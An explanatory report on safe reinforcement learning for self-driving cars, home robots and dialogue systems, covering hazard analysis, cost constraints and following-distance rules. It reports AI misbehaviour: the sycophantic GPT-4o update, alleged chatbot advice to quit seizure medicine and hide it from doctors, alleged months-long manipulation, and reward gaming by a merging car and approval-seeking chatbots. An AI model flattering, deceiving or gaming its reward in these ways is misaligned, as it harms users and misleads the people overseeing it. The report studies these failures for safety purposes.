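# Safe reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, robotic assistants and dialogue systems

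## What reinforcement learning is and why designers must answer for its safety

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The designer defines the reward and the system finds by trial and error what raises it, whereas in supervised learning the system learns to reproduce labels that people have given to examples. RL has produced programs that play backgammon and Go, and engineers now use it to train cars, robots and chatbots that deal with the public. Safe RL is the field concerned with preventing harm to people and property during training and after release.

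### A car that learns to merge

A driver merging onto a motorway has a few seconds to pull in ahead of a car in the next lane or drop behind it before the ramp ends. In *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schester (2024), working with Luis Ortiz, trained a simulated car to do this by controlling only its speed.

At each step the car's software receives a *state*, the situation expressed in numbers. In the simplest scene, with one merging car and two cars in the traffic lane, the state has six numbers: the gap and closing speed to the traffic car behind, the traffic car in front and the merge point. The software then chooses an *action*, here an acceleration between −5 and 4 metres per second squared. The simulator moves every vehicle forward and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Schester set 1,000 points for a successful merge, minus 100,000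 for a collision that was the merging car's fault and, oddly, minus 1,000,000 for one that was not. Speeding up or braking cost a few points each time. The designer has to choose these figures, because the mathematics does not determine how bad a crash is compared with a jerky ride.

The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Schester's policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 units, and at first it always chose full acceleration. During training, a program added random noise to each acceleration the network proposed, and gradually reduced the noise. Trying actions with unknown results in order to learn is called *exploration*. A system that always accelerates cannot learn what reward braking would bring. Once the network began to mix accelerating and braking, collisions fell quickly. The best version came after 350,000 attempts, or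 about 17.5 million decisions.

Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a list (S, A, P, r, γ) of the states, the actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training looks for the policy π that achieves

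max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

which is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. Schester set γ at 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value.

On ramps of 60 metres or more, the trained car had no collisions from any starting position in the tests. On a 30-metre ramp it always crashed from two positions, but Schester calculated that even ideal driving would end in a crash from there. Adding a second merging car and a stream of traffic gave similar results, except that half the test runs from one starting position on the longest ramp, 100 metres, ended in a collision. The neighbouring positions produced none. Longer training did not help. After about 7 million attempts, the network had learned to brake as hard as possible in every state. Schester remarks that this is counterintuitive, since people who have learned to merge do not usually get steadily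 worse at it.

The word "expected" in the formula also matters for safety, because a policy with a high average return can have a bad worst case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) repeats an example in which two policies have average returns of 311 and 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. Ordinary RL selects the first, although its worst case is 44 and the second's is 310. A designer who maximizes only the average therefore accepts, perhaps without noticing, a worst case 266 points lower in exchange for an average one point higher.

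### Where designers use it today

For driving, the trial and error takes place mainly in simulation. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driverless-taxi company Waymo describes training its driving software with rewards and penalties inside a simulator. This approach takes a lot of computation. According to *OPTED* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce it, RL needs a very large number of exploration steps, and if a policy works directly from sensor data, the computer has to render what the sensors would pick up at each step.

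Robots learn mostly in simulators or from fixed sets of demonstrations. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) warn that learning from scratch on the real machine is likely to be "highly unsafe". Training on real robots is nevertheless growing. As and Tirumala's team carried out more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car, starting from policies already trained in simulation. In *π*0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence goes further by having its robots practise the real task while people step in to correct them, and the resulting model can fold laundry in real homes.

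For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. Some of the ratings come from people's judgements, often through a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Using these ratings is called RL from human feedback.

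### Why the burden falls on designers

"Designer" here means the organisation that chooses the reward, decides where trials happen, sets the limits and picks the release date. Several features of RL are reasons to hold that organisation responsible for safety.

Learning by trial and error includes trials that cause harm. García and Fernández point out that random exploration can damage or injure both the learning system and outsiders. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, call safety violations unavoidable during exploration and conclude that training on real roads could not permit actions that cause damage. Schester's car crashed many times before it learned to brake, but nobody was hurt because it trained on a simulated road, a choice only the designer could make.

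The people most exposed have not agreed to the risk, and they cannot check it. A motorist in the traffic lane is not asked for consent before a learned policy pulls out in front of her, and access to the software would not help her much. Schester's network is tiny, yet its numerical settings do not reveal the bad starting position on the 100-metre ramp, which only systematic testing found. Production systems are vastly larger. Waymo regards a single network that turns raw pixels into steering commands as hard to understand, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the separate onboard layer that the company added to check the driving software's plans.

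A flaw in a policy appears in every copy of it, whereas one human driver's misjudgement does not appear in a hundred thousand other cars at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A repair spreads as fast as a fault, and the company restored the earlier version in about a day once it had decided to, but nobody else could have done so.

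Finally, these systems run all day among people and machines that respond to them. Schester describes how, in 2024, Waymo cars arranging themselves in a parking lot overnight honked at one another to avoid collisions and kept the neighbours awake. Honking at a car that is backing towards you is reasonable, but it became a nuisance when the other car ran the same software and honked too. No single passenger or neighbour could have corrected this, because the fault lay in how copies of the software interacted.

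This argument is about who can act before harm occurs, and with what information. It fails if someone else can do so equally well.

### Users, supervisors, courts and the market

Users know things the designer does not. OpenAI notes, for example, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users cannot reliably report harm that they enjoy. Before the April release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The company launched the model based on those signals and later called this the wrong decision, adding that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". OpenAI had the most to gain from blaming its customers' tastes, so its admission is fairly strong evidence that the responsibility lies with the designer. User feedback also leaves out anyone who is not a user, such as a motorist driving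 next to a self-driving car.

Human supervision works best where things happen slowly and one person watches one machine. In the robot experiments by As and colleagues, someone put the robot back in its starting position after each attempt. Merging leaves a person much less time to step in. Schester's simulation runs in steps of a tenth of a second, and the standard tests leave 0.8 seconds between traffic cars. Driver-assistance systems nonetheless require a person to stay alert and take over, possibly without notice. Remote operators can help a city robotaxi that has stopped because it cannot handle a situation, since stopping is usually acceptable at low speed, but it is a poor response at the end of a motorway ramp. Supervisors also have only as much authority as the designer gives them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the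 company released it anyway.

A judge, unlike either group, can order compensation and compel a company to produce its records, and that prospect gives the company a reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after an injury, and the injured person has to connect the injury to somebody's decision. Schester observes that companies tend to blame the driver after accidents, because the official classification of most systems on sale requires the driver to remain in control, whatever impression the car gives. The connection is even less direct with a chatbot, where the harm may be a rash decision made weeks after a series of agreeable replies. Liability therefore gives the designer a stronger motive to prevent harm, but it does not add anyone else who could have prevented it.

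Of the alternatives to holding designers responsible, market pressure has the strongest case in driving, because crashes are visible, they make news, and customers can go elsewhere. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had reduced serious-injury crashes more than ten-fold compared with human drivers, which gives prospective passengers some evidence of safety. Rarer harms take much longer to compare, and Schester cites an estimate that showing a car to be safe may take billions of miles. A new company or software update has no such record. With dialogue systems, the market can reward harm, because the quality that harms users may also be the one that brings them back.

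So outside pressure mostly works by changing what designers do, and without it they would probably do less. But the company that profits from a release also judges whether the product is ready. Waymo worries that without a separate evaluation system, its driving software could end up "grading its own homework", and the same worry applies to firms. Making designers responsible for safety makes sense only if they must show their evidence to people who can reject it.

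### What "safe" means, and how firmly anyone can claim it

In the standard definition, from García and Fernández, safe RL is the process of learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are separate obligations. A car that crashes thousands of times in a simulator and then drives without incident has met the deployment obligation. A robot that keeps learning in somebody's kitchen has to meet both at once, because it tries out new actions around the people who live there.

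The "and/or" allows for work that deals with only one phase. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter goal of satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. Like most recent work, it expresses this goal as a constrained MDP, in which the policy must keep a separate measure of harm under a limit.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as safe, and researchers disagree. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several answers. In one, people label some states unsafe, and a safe system never enters them. In another, a system is safe if it can always undo its errors by returning to the state it was in before. A third requires the system to act and reason in line with human desires. The first suits a car, because a collision is an easy state to label. The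 second has some appeal for a household robot, though it would count breaking a plate as unsafe. Something like the third is hard to avoid for a chatbot, although it is by far the vaguest of the three.

Claims of safety also differ in strength. A *guarantee* is a proof under stated assumptions. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 90 metres (v²/2a), so a controller that always keeps more than 90 clear metres ahead will not hit a stationary obstacle. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 180 metres. The proof is still correct, but its braking assumption no longer holds. Proofs can also show that something is impossible. Schester cites earlier work showing that no controller can rule out every collision between two merging vehicles that do not coordinate.

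*Assurance* is all the evidence that a system is safe enough, including proofs, simulations, road data, expert judgement and the process for weighing them. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes one version, with twelve acceptance criteria and a governance structure that the company applies before major software updates or expansion into new areas. Schester's collision tables would also count as assurance. They record how a policy behaved in particular tests, and a coarser set of tests could easily have missed the failure on the 100-metre ramp.

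Much less can be proved about the safety of conversation, because no accepted formula measures how far a supportive reply is from a harmful one. OpenAI describes its pre-release evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users. In April 2025 those evaluations generally looked good, but none of the checks used to decide on release tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

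## Listing what can go wrong on the road, in the home and in conversation

Safety work starts with hazard analysis, which means listing what could go wrong. A release check can only catch a problem that somebody thought to look for, and a hazard missing from the list will probably be missing from the limits, the tests and the monitoring too.

### From a loss to an unsafe action

One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. John Thomas sets out its steps in a chapter of the *STPA Handbook*. Analysts first name the losses, which can be anything stakeholders are unwilling to lose, such as a life, a vehicle or private information. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A toxic release from a chemical plant is a hazard even when the wind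 blows away from the town, because the engineers can control the release but not the wind. "Brake failure" is only one possible cause of a hazard. Thomas would instead have analysts write that the vehicle comes too close to an obstacle, which also covers late braking and a driver who never saw the obstacle.

Next the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would produce a hazard. Thomas gives four possibilities: the controller fails to give a needed command; it gives one that causes the hazard; it gives the right command too early, too late or out of order; or it stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it going too long. Thomas calls these categories provably complete, but the analysts still have to think of the circumstances within each one. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes are essential during landing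 but dangerous during take-off, so the analysts need to specify when the brakes are applied.

The last step is to explain how the controller could come to act that way. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters in the air because its information wrongly indicates that the craft is on the ground. Such software can work exactly as designed and still cause a loss. This step is harder with a learned policy. Schester's merging network keeps no separate record of the other cars' estimated positions, so analysts can't check those estimates for errors.

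STPA is a worst-case method. Thomas wants analysts to record a dangerous command even when a backup exists, because the backup may not work. To set priorities, carmakers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, the terms used in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the circumstances arise, and controllability is whether the driver or anyone else could still prevent the harm. Worse combinations bring stricter design requirements. Controllability needs rethinking for a system with no driver, since the only people able to intervene may be a passenger in the back seat or the person about to be hit.

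### A parked van on a 30 mph street

When a driverless car passes a parked van on a street with a 30 mph limit, the possible loss is a pedestrian's life. The hazard is that the car is moving too fast to stop within the stretch of road its sensors can see. The unsafe action is holding a speed of 13 metres per second (about 29 mph), which is unsafe because the van hides part of the pavement.

Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 13 metres per second (29 mph). The software takes half a second to react, and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 6.5 metres before the brakes act. Over the remaining 5.5 metres its speed falls to √(13² − 2 × 5 × 5.5), so it hits the child at 10.7 metres per second (24 mph). A car doing 8 metres per second (18 mph) would travel 4 metres before the brakes act and another 6.4 metres while stopping, which leaves 1.6 metres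 to spare. The faster car's mistake was its speed before the child came into view, even though it was obeying the speed limit and had a clear lane ahead. A list of hazards that included only "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian" would miss this mistake. In similar circumstances, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle in January 2026.

All three ratings are bad. The child could die, exposure is close to constant because most city streets have parked vans, and neither a passenger nor a remote operator can do anything useful in half a second.

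Other entries for cars take the same form. The car proceeds against a stop signal, as Waymo's cars have done at stopped school buses, or follows its usual path through a rare road layout, such as a lane that a road crew rerouted that morning. It is easy to underestimate how often a fleet will meet a rare layout. If each of 3,650 cars meets a certain layout once in ten years, as an ordinary driver might, the fleet will meet it about once a day.

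Harm on the road is at least immediate and countable. A collision happens at a specific time and place and usually leaves damage that a police officer or an insurer can inspect. Counts can still miss some crashes. For example, a car that brakes for no reason may cause the driver behind to swerve into someone else, and that crash may never appear in the first car's record.

### Switching off a robot that has to balance

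Most mobile robots in warehouses keep people safe by measuring the distance to the nearest person and stopping if it gets too small. The robotics executive Melonie Wise explains in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that this doesn't carry over to humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, because their main value is in touching things. A household robot has to hand someone a cup, and perhaps some day hold a person's arm.

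The analysis has to distinguish safe contact from harmful contact. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand, even though the motion may be identical. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) points out that the danger of a contact depends on its force, its duration and the part of the body it hits, and that these vary greatly from one person to the next. A grip that steadies an adult could injure a toddler or a frail person. A product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq in 2026 says sellers of home robots should warn buyers about limits such as misreading commands, gripping too hard and being unable to reliably tell a child from an adult.

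Switching off a humanoid robot can itself be dangerous. In Prather and Keller (2025), *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a study group of the engineering body IEEE put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If it loses power, it is likely to collapse and may trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

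In this row, the loss is a crushed person, and the hazard is an unsupported 66-kilogram robot within falling distance of someone. The unsafe action is cutting the power, and the circumstance is that somebody is standing next to the robot, which is also when somebody is most likely to press the stop button. If the robot falls like a rigid, uniform rod of length L pivoting at the feet, its top hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is gravitational acceleration. For a height of 1.63 metres, that is about 6.9 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot bends at the hips and knees and would land differently, but the blow would still be heavy. Leaving the power on can be just as dangerous if the robot has closed its hand on someone's wrist, so the stop command needs two entries, one for giving it and one for withholding it.

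Prather and Keller grade robots by what happens when someone presses the emergency stop button. In the lowest grade, the button cuts power to every component at once. In the next, brakes absorb the energy of the movement. Above that, the robot curls up to reduce the area it could hit. A more capable robot checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position, which may require a reserve of power in the joints. In the highest grade, the robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone nearby. This grade limits everything the robot does, and a robot leaning over a bed to help someone up could hardly meet it.

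Manufacturers are trying their own ways to reduce the danger of falling robots. The German company Neura makes a two-legged robot weighing 176 pounds (80 kilograms). In a mid-2026 report carried by Mint, its founder said that after a fault the robot tries to recover its balance and otherwise collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate puts its robots on wheels with the battery in the base, which avoids most of the danger but leaves them unable to climb stairs. The ISO committee draft of an international standard for balancing robots covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it doesn't apply to homes.

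### The humanoid incidents of 2026

In March 2026 a dancing humanoid robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began knocking tableware about. Three employees held it back while one of them tried to shut it off with an app, according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026). The restaurant said staff had moved the robot closer to a table at a guest's request. It denied any malfunction and said the moves were pre-programmed, HotNews.ro reported in *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*. An NBC technology analyst thought the robot should have had an emergency switch and that the staff did not seem to know how to use it.

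In June a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about how slowly the staff reacted. Prada (2026) wrote in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot had been functioning "as intended". If they were right, this is a textbook STPA entry, because the kick was part of the act and became unsafe when a child stood within reach of the leg.

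In September, a robot at a demonstration in China kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands, and he could not regain control until he retrieved it, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. Nobody was injured, and nobody has announced a cause. Infobae's November round-up, *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), describes another dancing G1 that turned unexpectedly towards the front row and struck a child in the face with its outstretched arm.

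Humanoid makers say they know of nobody whom one of these robots has seriously hurt or killed, according to the Mint report. The public incidents are consistent with that, but the statement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The companies are selling the machines and can report only what they have heard about, and they give no total of operating hours from which to calculate an injury rate. Some of the robots in regular work, such as those Agility has placed in an auto-parts factory, also operate inside a Plexiglas cage, which separates them from people. The G1 weighs 35 kilograms and the largest humanoids now approach 90, so a kick that winds a child is a poor guide to the harm a machine more than twice as heavy would do by falling on one.

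### Advice that nobody else hears

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, drew up a schedule that took her seizure medicine down to nothing in about 25 days without a doctor's approval. They also allege that it urged her to keep the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a recognised complication of the condition. The parents blame the withdrawal of the medicine, but no court has established that, as Khaama Press notes in *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice*.

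The allegation makes a clear row, whatever a court decides. The loss is a patient's life, and the hazard is a patient stopping a medicine she needs without supervision. The unsafe action is supplying the schedule, and the circumstance is that the medicine controls seizures and no doctor has agreed to stop it. Severity is about as high as it can be. On exposure, OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, so a fault that affected one in a million of them would reach more than 300 people a week. The patient's doctors are best placed to intervene, but by the parents' account the chatbot advised against telling them.

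The family's lawyers compare two rules in OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. In hazard analysis terms, the lawyers are accusing the company of ranking its losses wrongly. The comparison is damaging to OpenAI, but an absolute ban on discussing prescriptions would also cause harm. Someone who has just taken two tablets by mistake needs an answer, so the table should also include refusing to give one.

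Other dialogue hazards fit the remaining categories. A mishandled crisis, for example, is often a missing action. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life at around two in the morning and that the company alerted nobody in the 23 days before his death. His mother told LBCI, in *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up." Sending an alert can also be unsafe, such as when it goes to someone the user fears, so designers face the same two-sided problem as with the robot's off switch.

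Reinforced delusions and dependence usually build up over many conversations, and any single reply might look acceptable. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, filed two more suits for adults who, according to their lawyers, suffered psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with its Gemini chatbot and hiding her distress from her family. They say she once asked the chatbot how to stop her addiction to it. According to Common Dreams, Google replied that it had built the hotline information from its search engine into its AI features. Hotline information addresses a moment of crisis but not a habit that has lasted for months.

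All of these are allegations. By the end of 2025 there were at least ten such suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, according to Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*. The suits concerned six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled five cases, including one brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming a deep relationship with the company's bots. The settlement ended her case without a finding on what caused his death. The terms of the settlements were not available, and Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported no admission of liability.

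Causation would be hard to prove. Simpson, a psychiatrist, expects companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI went further in one case and blamed the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, to the extent that anything caused it, on his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. The defence has some force, because people in distress do seek out company, and a lawsuit doesn't show how many similar users came to no harm. It is much weaker as an argument about design, because an analyst who knows that distressed people will turn to a chatbot has to list them among the circumstances that could lead to harm, whether the illness or the chatbot use came first.

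Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots daily, and some say they do so "almost constantly", according to a December 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Duffy cites. These figures include homework help as well as companionship, so they give only an upper bound on how many young people might come to depend on a chatbot. Robots can pose this risk too, and Prather and Keller list emotional dependence among the risks of robots that care for elderly people. Of the 121 studies on humanoids that Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, most dealt with physical safety and fewer with social and ethical effects.

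### Which hazards come from learning

Many entries on these lists have nothing to do with RL. One way to identify them is to ask whether the hazard would remain if programmers had written the same behaviour by hand. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 case in which an industrial robot arm killed a worker who had stepped into its cell after adjusting a sensor. Any powerful machine could kill someone this way. The Haidilao robot was performing a fixed routine. A misread traffic signal, a stolen password and a flat battery are dangerous with or without a learned policy.

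RL adds the hazards of exploration. Eder and colleagues note that the person exposed to them may be the one teaching the robot.

It also adds the possibility of raising the reward without doing the job, which researchers call gaming the reward. Schester's scores for a successful merge and for a collision that is the car's own fault give a simple illustration. If a merge ends in such a collision with probability q, its expected reward, ignoring discounting and small penalties, is

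1,000(1 − q) − 100,000q

which is negative once q exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If stopping on the ramp costs nothing, a car that is not yet good at merging scores better by never trying. No programmer would have written that rule, yet it follows from the numbers. A chatbot can game its reward too, by flattering the people whose approval it is trained to earn.

The remaining addition is drift, a change in behaviour after somebody has judged the system safe. Ordinary software updates can also introduce faults, but a programmer can usually identify the lines that changed. Retraining can shift a policy's behaviour in situations that nobody meant to alter, as the flattering GPT-4o update did. A robot that keeps learning in the home has no fixed version to analyse. The industrial guidance that Eder and colleagues examined called for hazard analysis of the finished system before anyone used it, which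 doesn't fit a machine that learns new tasks on the job. Assessing the safety of a human demonstration isn't enough either, because the robot may move differently. In one experiment they describe, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration but used quite different hand motions, because its grip and hand differed from the person's.

The Wan allegations show how hard it can be to tell whether training for approval caused a hazard. A model trained only to imitate text might also produce a dangerous schedule. Praise for refusing a blood test looks more like a result of training for approval, but confirming this would require testing versions of the model with and without that training.

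| Setting | How fast harm arrives | Who can see it | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Within seconds, often too fast for a person to step in | Almost anyone: a crash leaves damage and usually a record, though near misses may leave none | Repairs fix vehicles; deaths and many serious injuries are permanent |
| Robots in the home | Under a second for a blow, a few seconds for a fall, months for dependence | Often only the person hurt, who may be too young or too frail to report it | Bruises heal and plates are replaceable; a crushing injury or a bad burn may be permanent |
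| Dialogue systems | Days for dangerous advice, weeks or months for delusion and dependence | The user, and the company if it reads the transcript; families may learn of it afterwards | The company can withdraw a model in a day, but not the advice that a user has already followed; some users recover, and a death is permanent |

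## Turning safety into limits a machine can check

To check a hazard list, software needs a number and a threshold that the number must not cross. In a constrained MDP, the number is the *cost* c(s, a), which scores the harm of taking action a in state s. Designers also have to decide how to combine the costs over the steps of one run and over many runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to do this.

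### Averages, chances and worst cases

Suppose a care home is choosing between two delivery robots. One scrapes the door frame on every trip, which the designers score as a cost of 1. The other knocks a resident over once in every 1,000 trips, at a cost of 1,000, and makes the rest cleanly. Both average a cost of 1 per trip, so a limit on average cost treats them the same, while a limit on the cost of any single trip can allow the first and rule out the second.

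| What the limit applies to | Robot that scrapes the door | Robot that knocks someone over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost of a trip | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that a trip costs more than 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Highest cost on any trip | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 100 |

The most popular form limits the expected total cost:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the threshold. This form suits small, frequent harms that can reasonably offset one another, such as scraped paint. It cannot distinguish between the two robots, because a rare disaster and a constant nuisance can have the same average. Discounting can also understate later harms. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and γ is 0.99, a crash 30 seconds from now counts for about 5% of a crash now. Wachi and colleagues give the cost its own discount factor, so designers don't have to reuse the one they chose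 for the reward.

A second form limits the probability of a violation:

P( the system enters an unsafe state at any step ) ≤ ξ

This limit suits a harm that is serious whenever it happens, such as hitting a pedestrian. It ignores how bad each violation is, so with ξ at 1% the second robot would pass even if the resident died. The probability is also hard to handle directly, so some researchers limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, as Wachi and colleagues explain. That number is never smaller than the probability, because every run with a violation adds at least one step to the count. This makes the substitute cautious, sometimes very cautious. If each violation lasts 20 steps, limiting the expected count to 0.001 per run allows violations in at most 1 run in 20,000.

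A limit at every step leaves no room for averaging:

P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξₜ ) = 1, for every step t

The threshold can change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. This constraint suits quantities the system can measure and control as it runs, such as its own speed or grip. It works badly when outside events can push the cost over the threshold, because there may then be no policy that satisfies the constraint. A weaker version requires only the average cost across runs to stay under the threshold at each step, so it still allows rare disasters.

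The last row of the table uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that is not among the survey's seven. It is the average cost of the worst share α of runs:

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[ max(C − z, 0) ] / α } ≤ ξ

C is the total cost of a run, and the minimizing z is the cost at which the worst share of runs begins. CVaR suits harms that vary greatly in size, since making the fall ten times as costly raises the second robot's figure from 100 to 1,000. But CVaR is hard to measure, because even a test of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of including no fall, and the robot would then appear to have a CVaR of zero.

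### How far to stay behind another car

For cars, the best-known limit that must hold at every step is a minimum following distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, includes it in a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No rule can prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it, so RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes one. The rules are based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

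Two cars travel in one lane, the rear one at speed v and the front one at speed u. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which is lower than B.

The front car stops after u²/(2B). The rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² before it brakes, by which time its speed is v + aρ, and it needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The gap has to make up the difference:

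d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If this is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars stop, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car travels 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car travels 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 43 metres, or 2.2 seconds at the initial speed. The traffic cars in Schester's merging tests were 0.8 seconds apart.

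When the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond in time and brake. This prevents a collision because the gap must shrink to d before the cars can collide, and d is defined as just enough room for the rear car to stop. The car applies this test to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest result. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the car-following rule. The proof is written in KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

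The distance depends heavily on the four figures. If the rear car's brakes manage only 2.5 metres per second squared, it rises to 78 metres. Changing only the response time, from half a second to one second, makes it 63 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where a slow connection lengthens the response time.

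The rear car also cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. A higher assumed value for B covers more cars, but it lengthens every gap. With no upper limit on B, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. The distance here would then be 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to help choose the figures. That seems right, because the choice trades one group's safety against another's convenience, and the proof can't settle that trade-off.

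### A pedestrian the car cannot see

The rule on following distance covers vehicles that the sensors can detect. For hidden road users, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the car to plan as though something might be in every hidden spot, moving at any possible speed, unless that situation would be "unreasonable". Without some exception, a car could never pull out past a building that hides part of the road. But they apply the exception to a child behind a parked car, and let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into its path.

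A car could therefore follow RSS while passing the parked van from the hazard list too fast to stop for a child, and under the rules it would not be responsible for the collision. A regulator could lower the speed that counts as unreasonable near a school.

A stricter limit drops the assumption and requires the car to be able to stop within the distance D at which a person stepping out would first be visible:

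vρ + v²/(2b) ≤ D, which gives v ≤ √(b²ρ² + 2bD) − bρ

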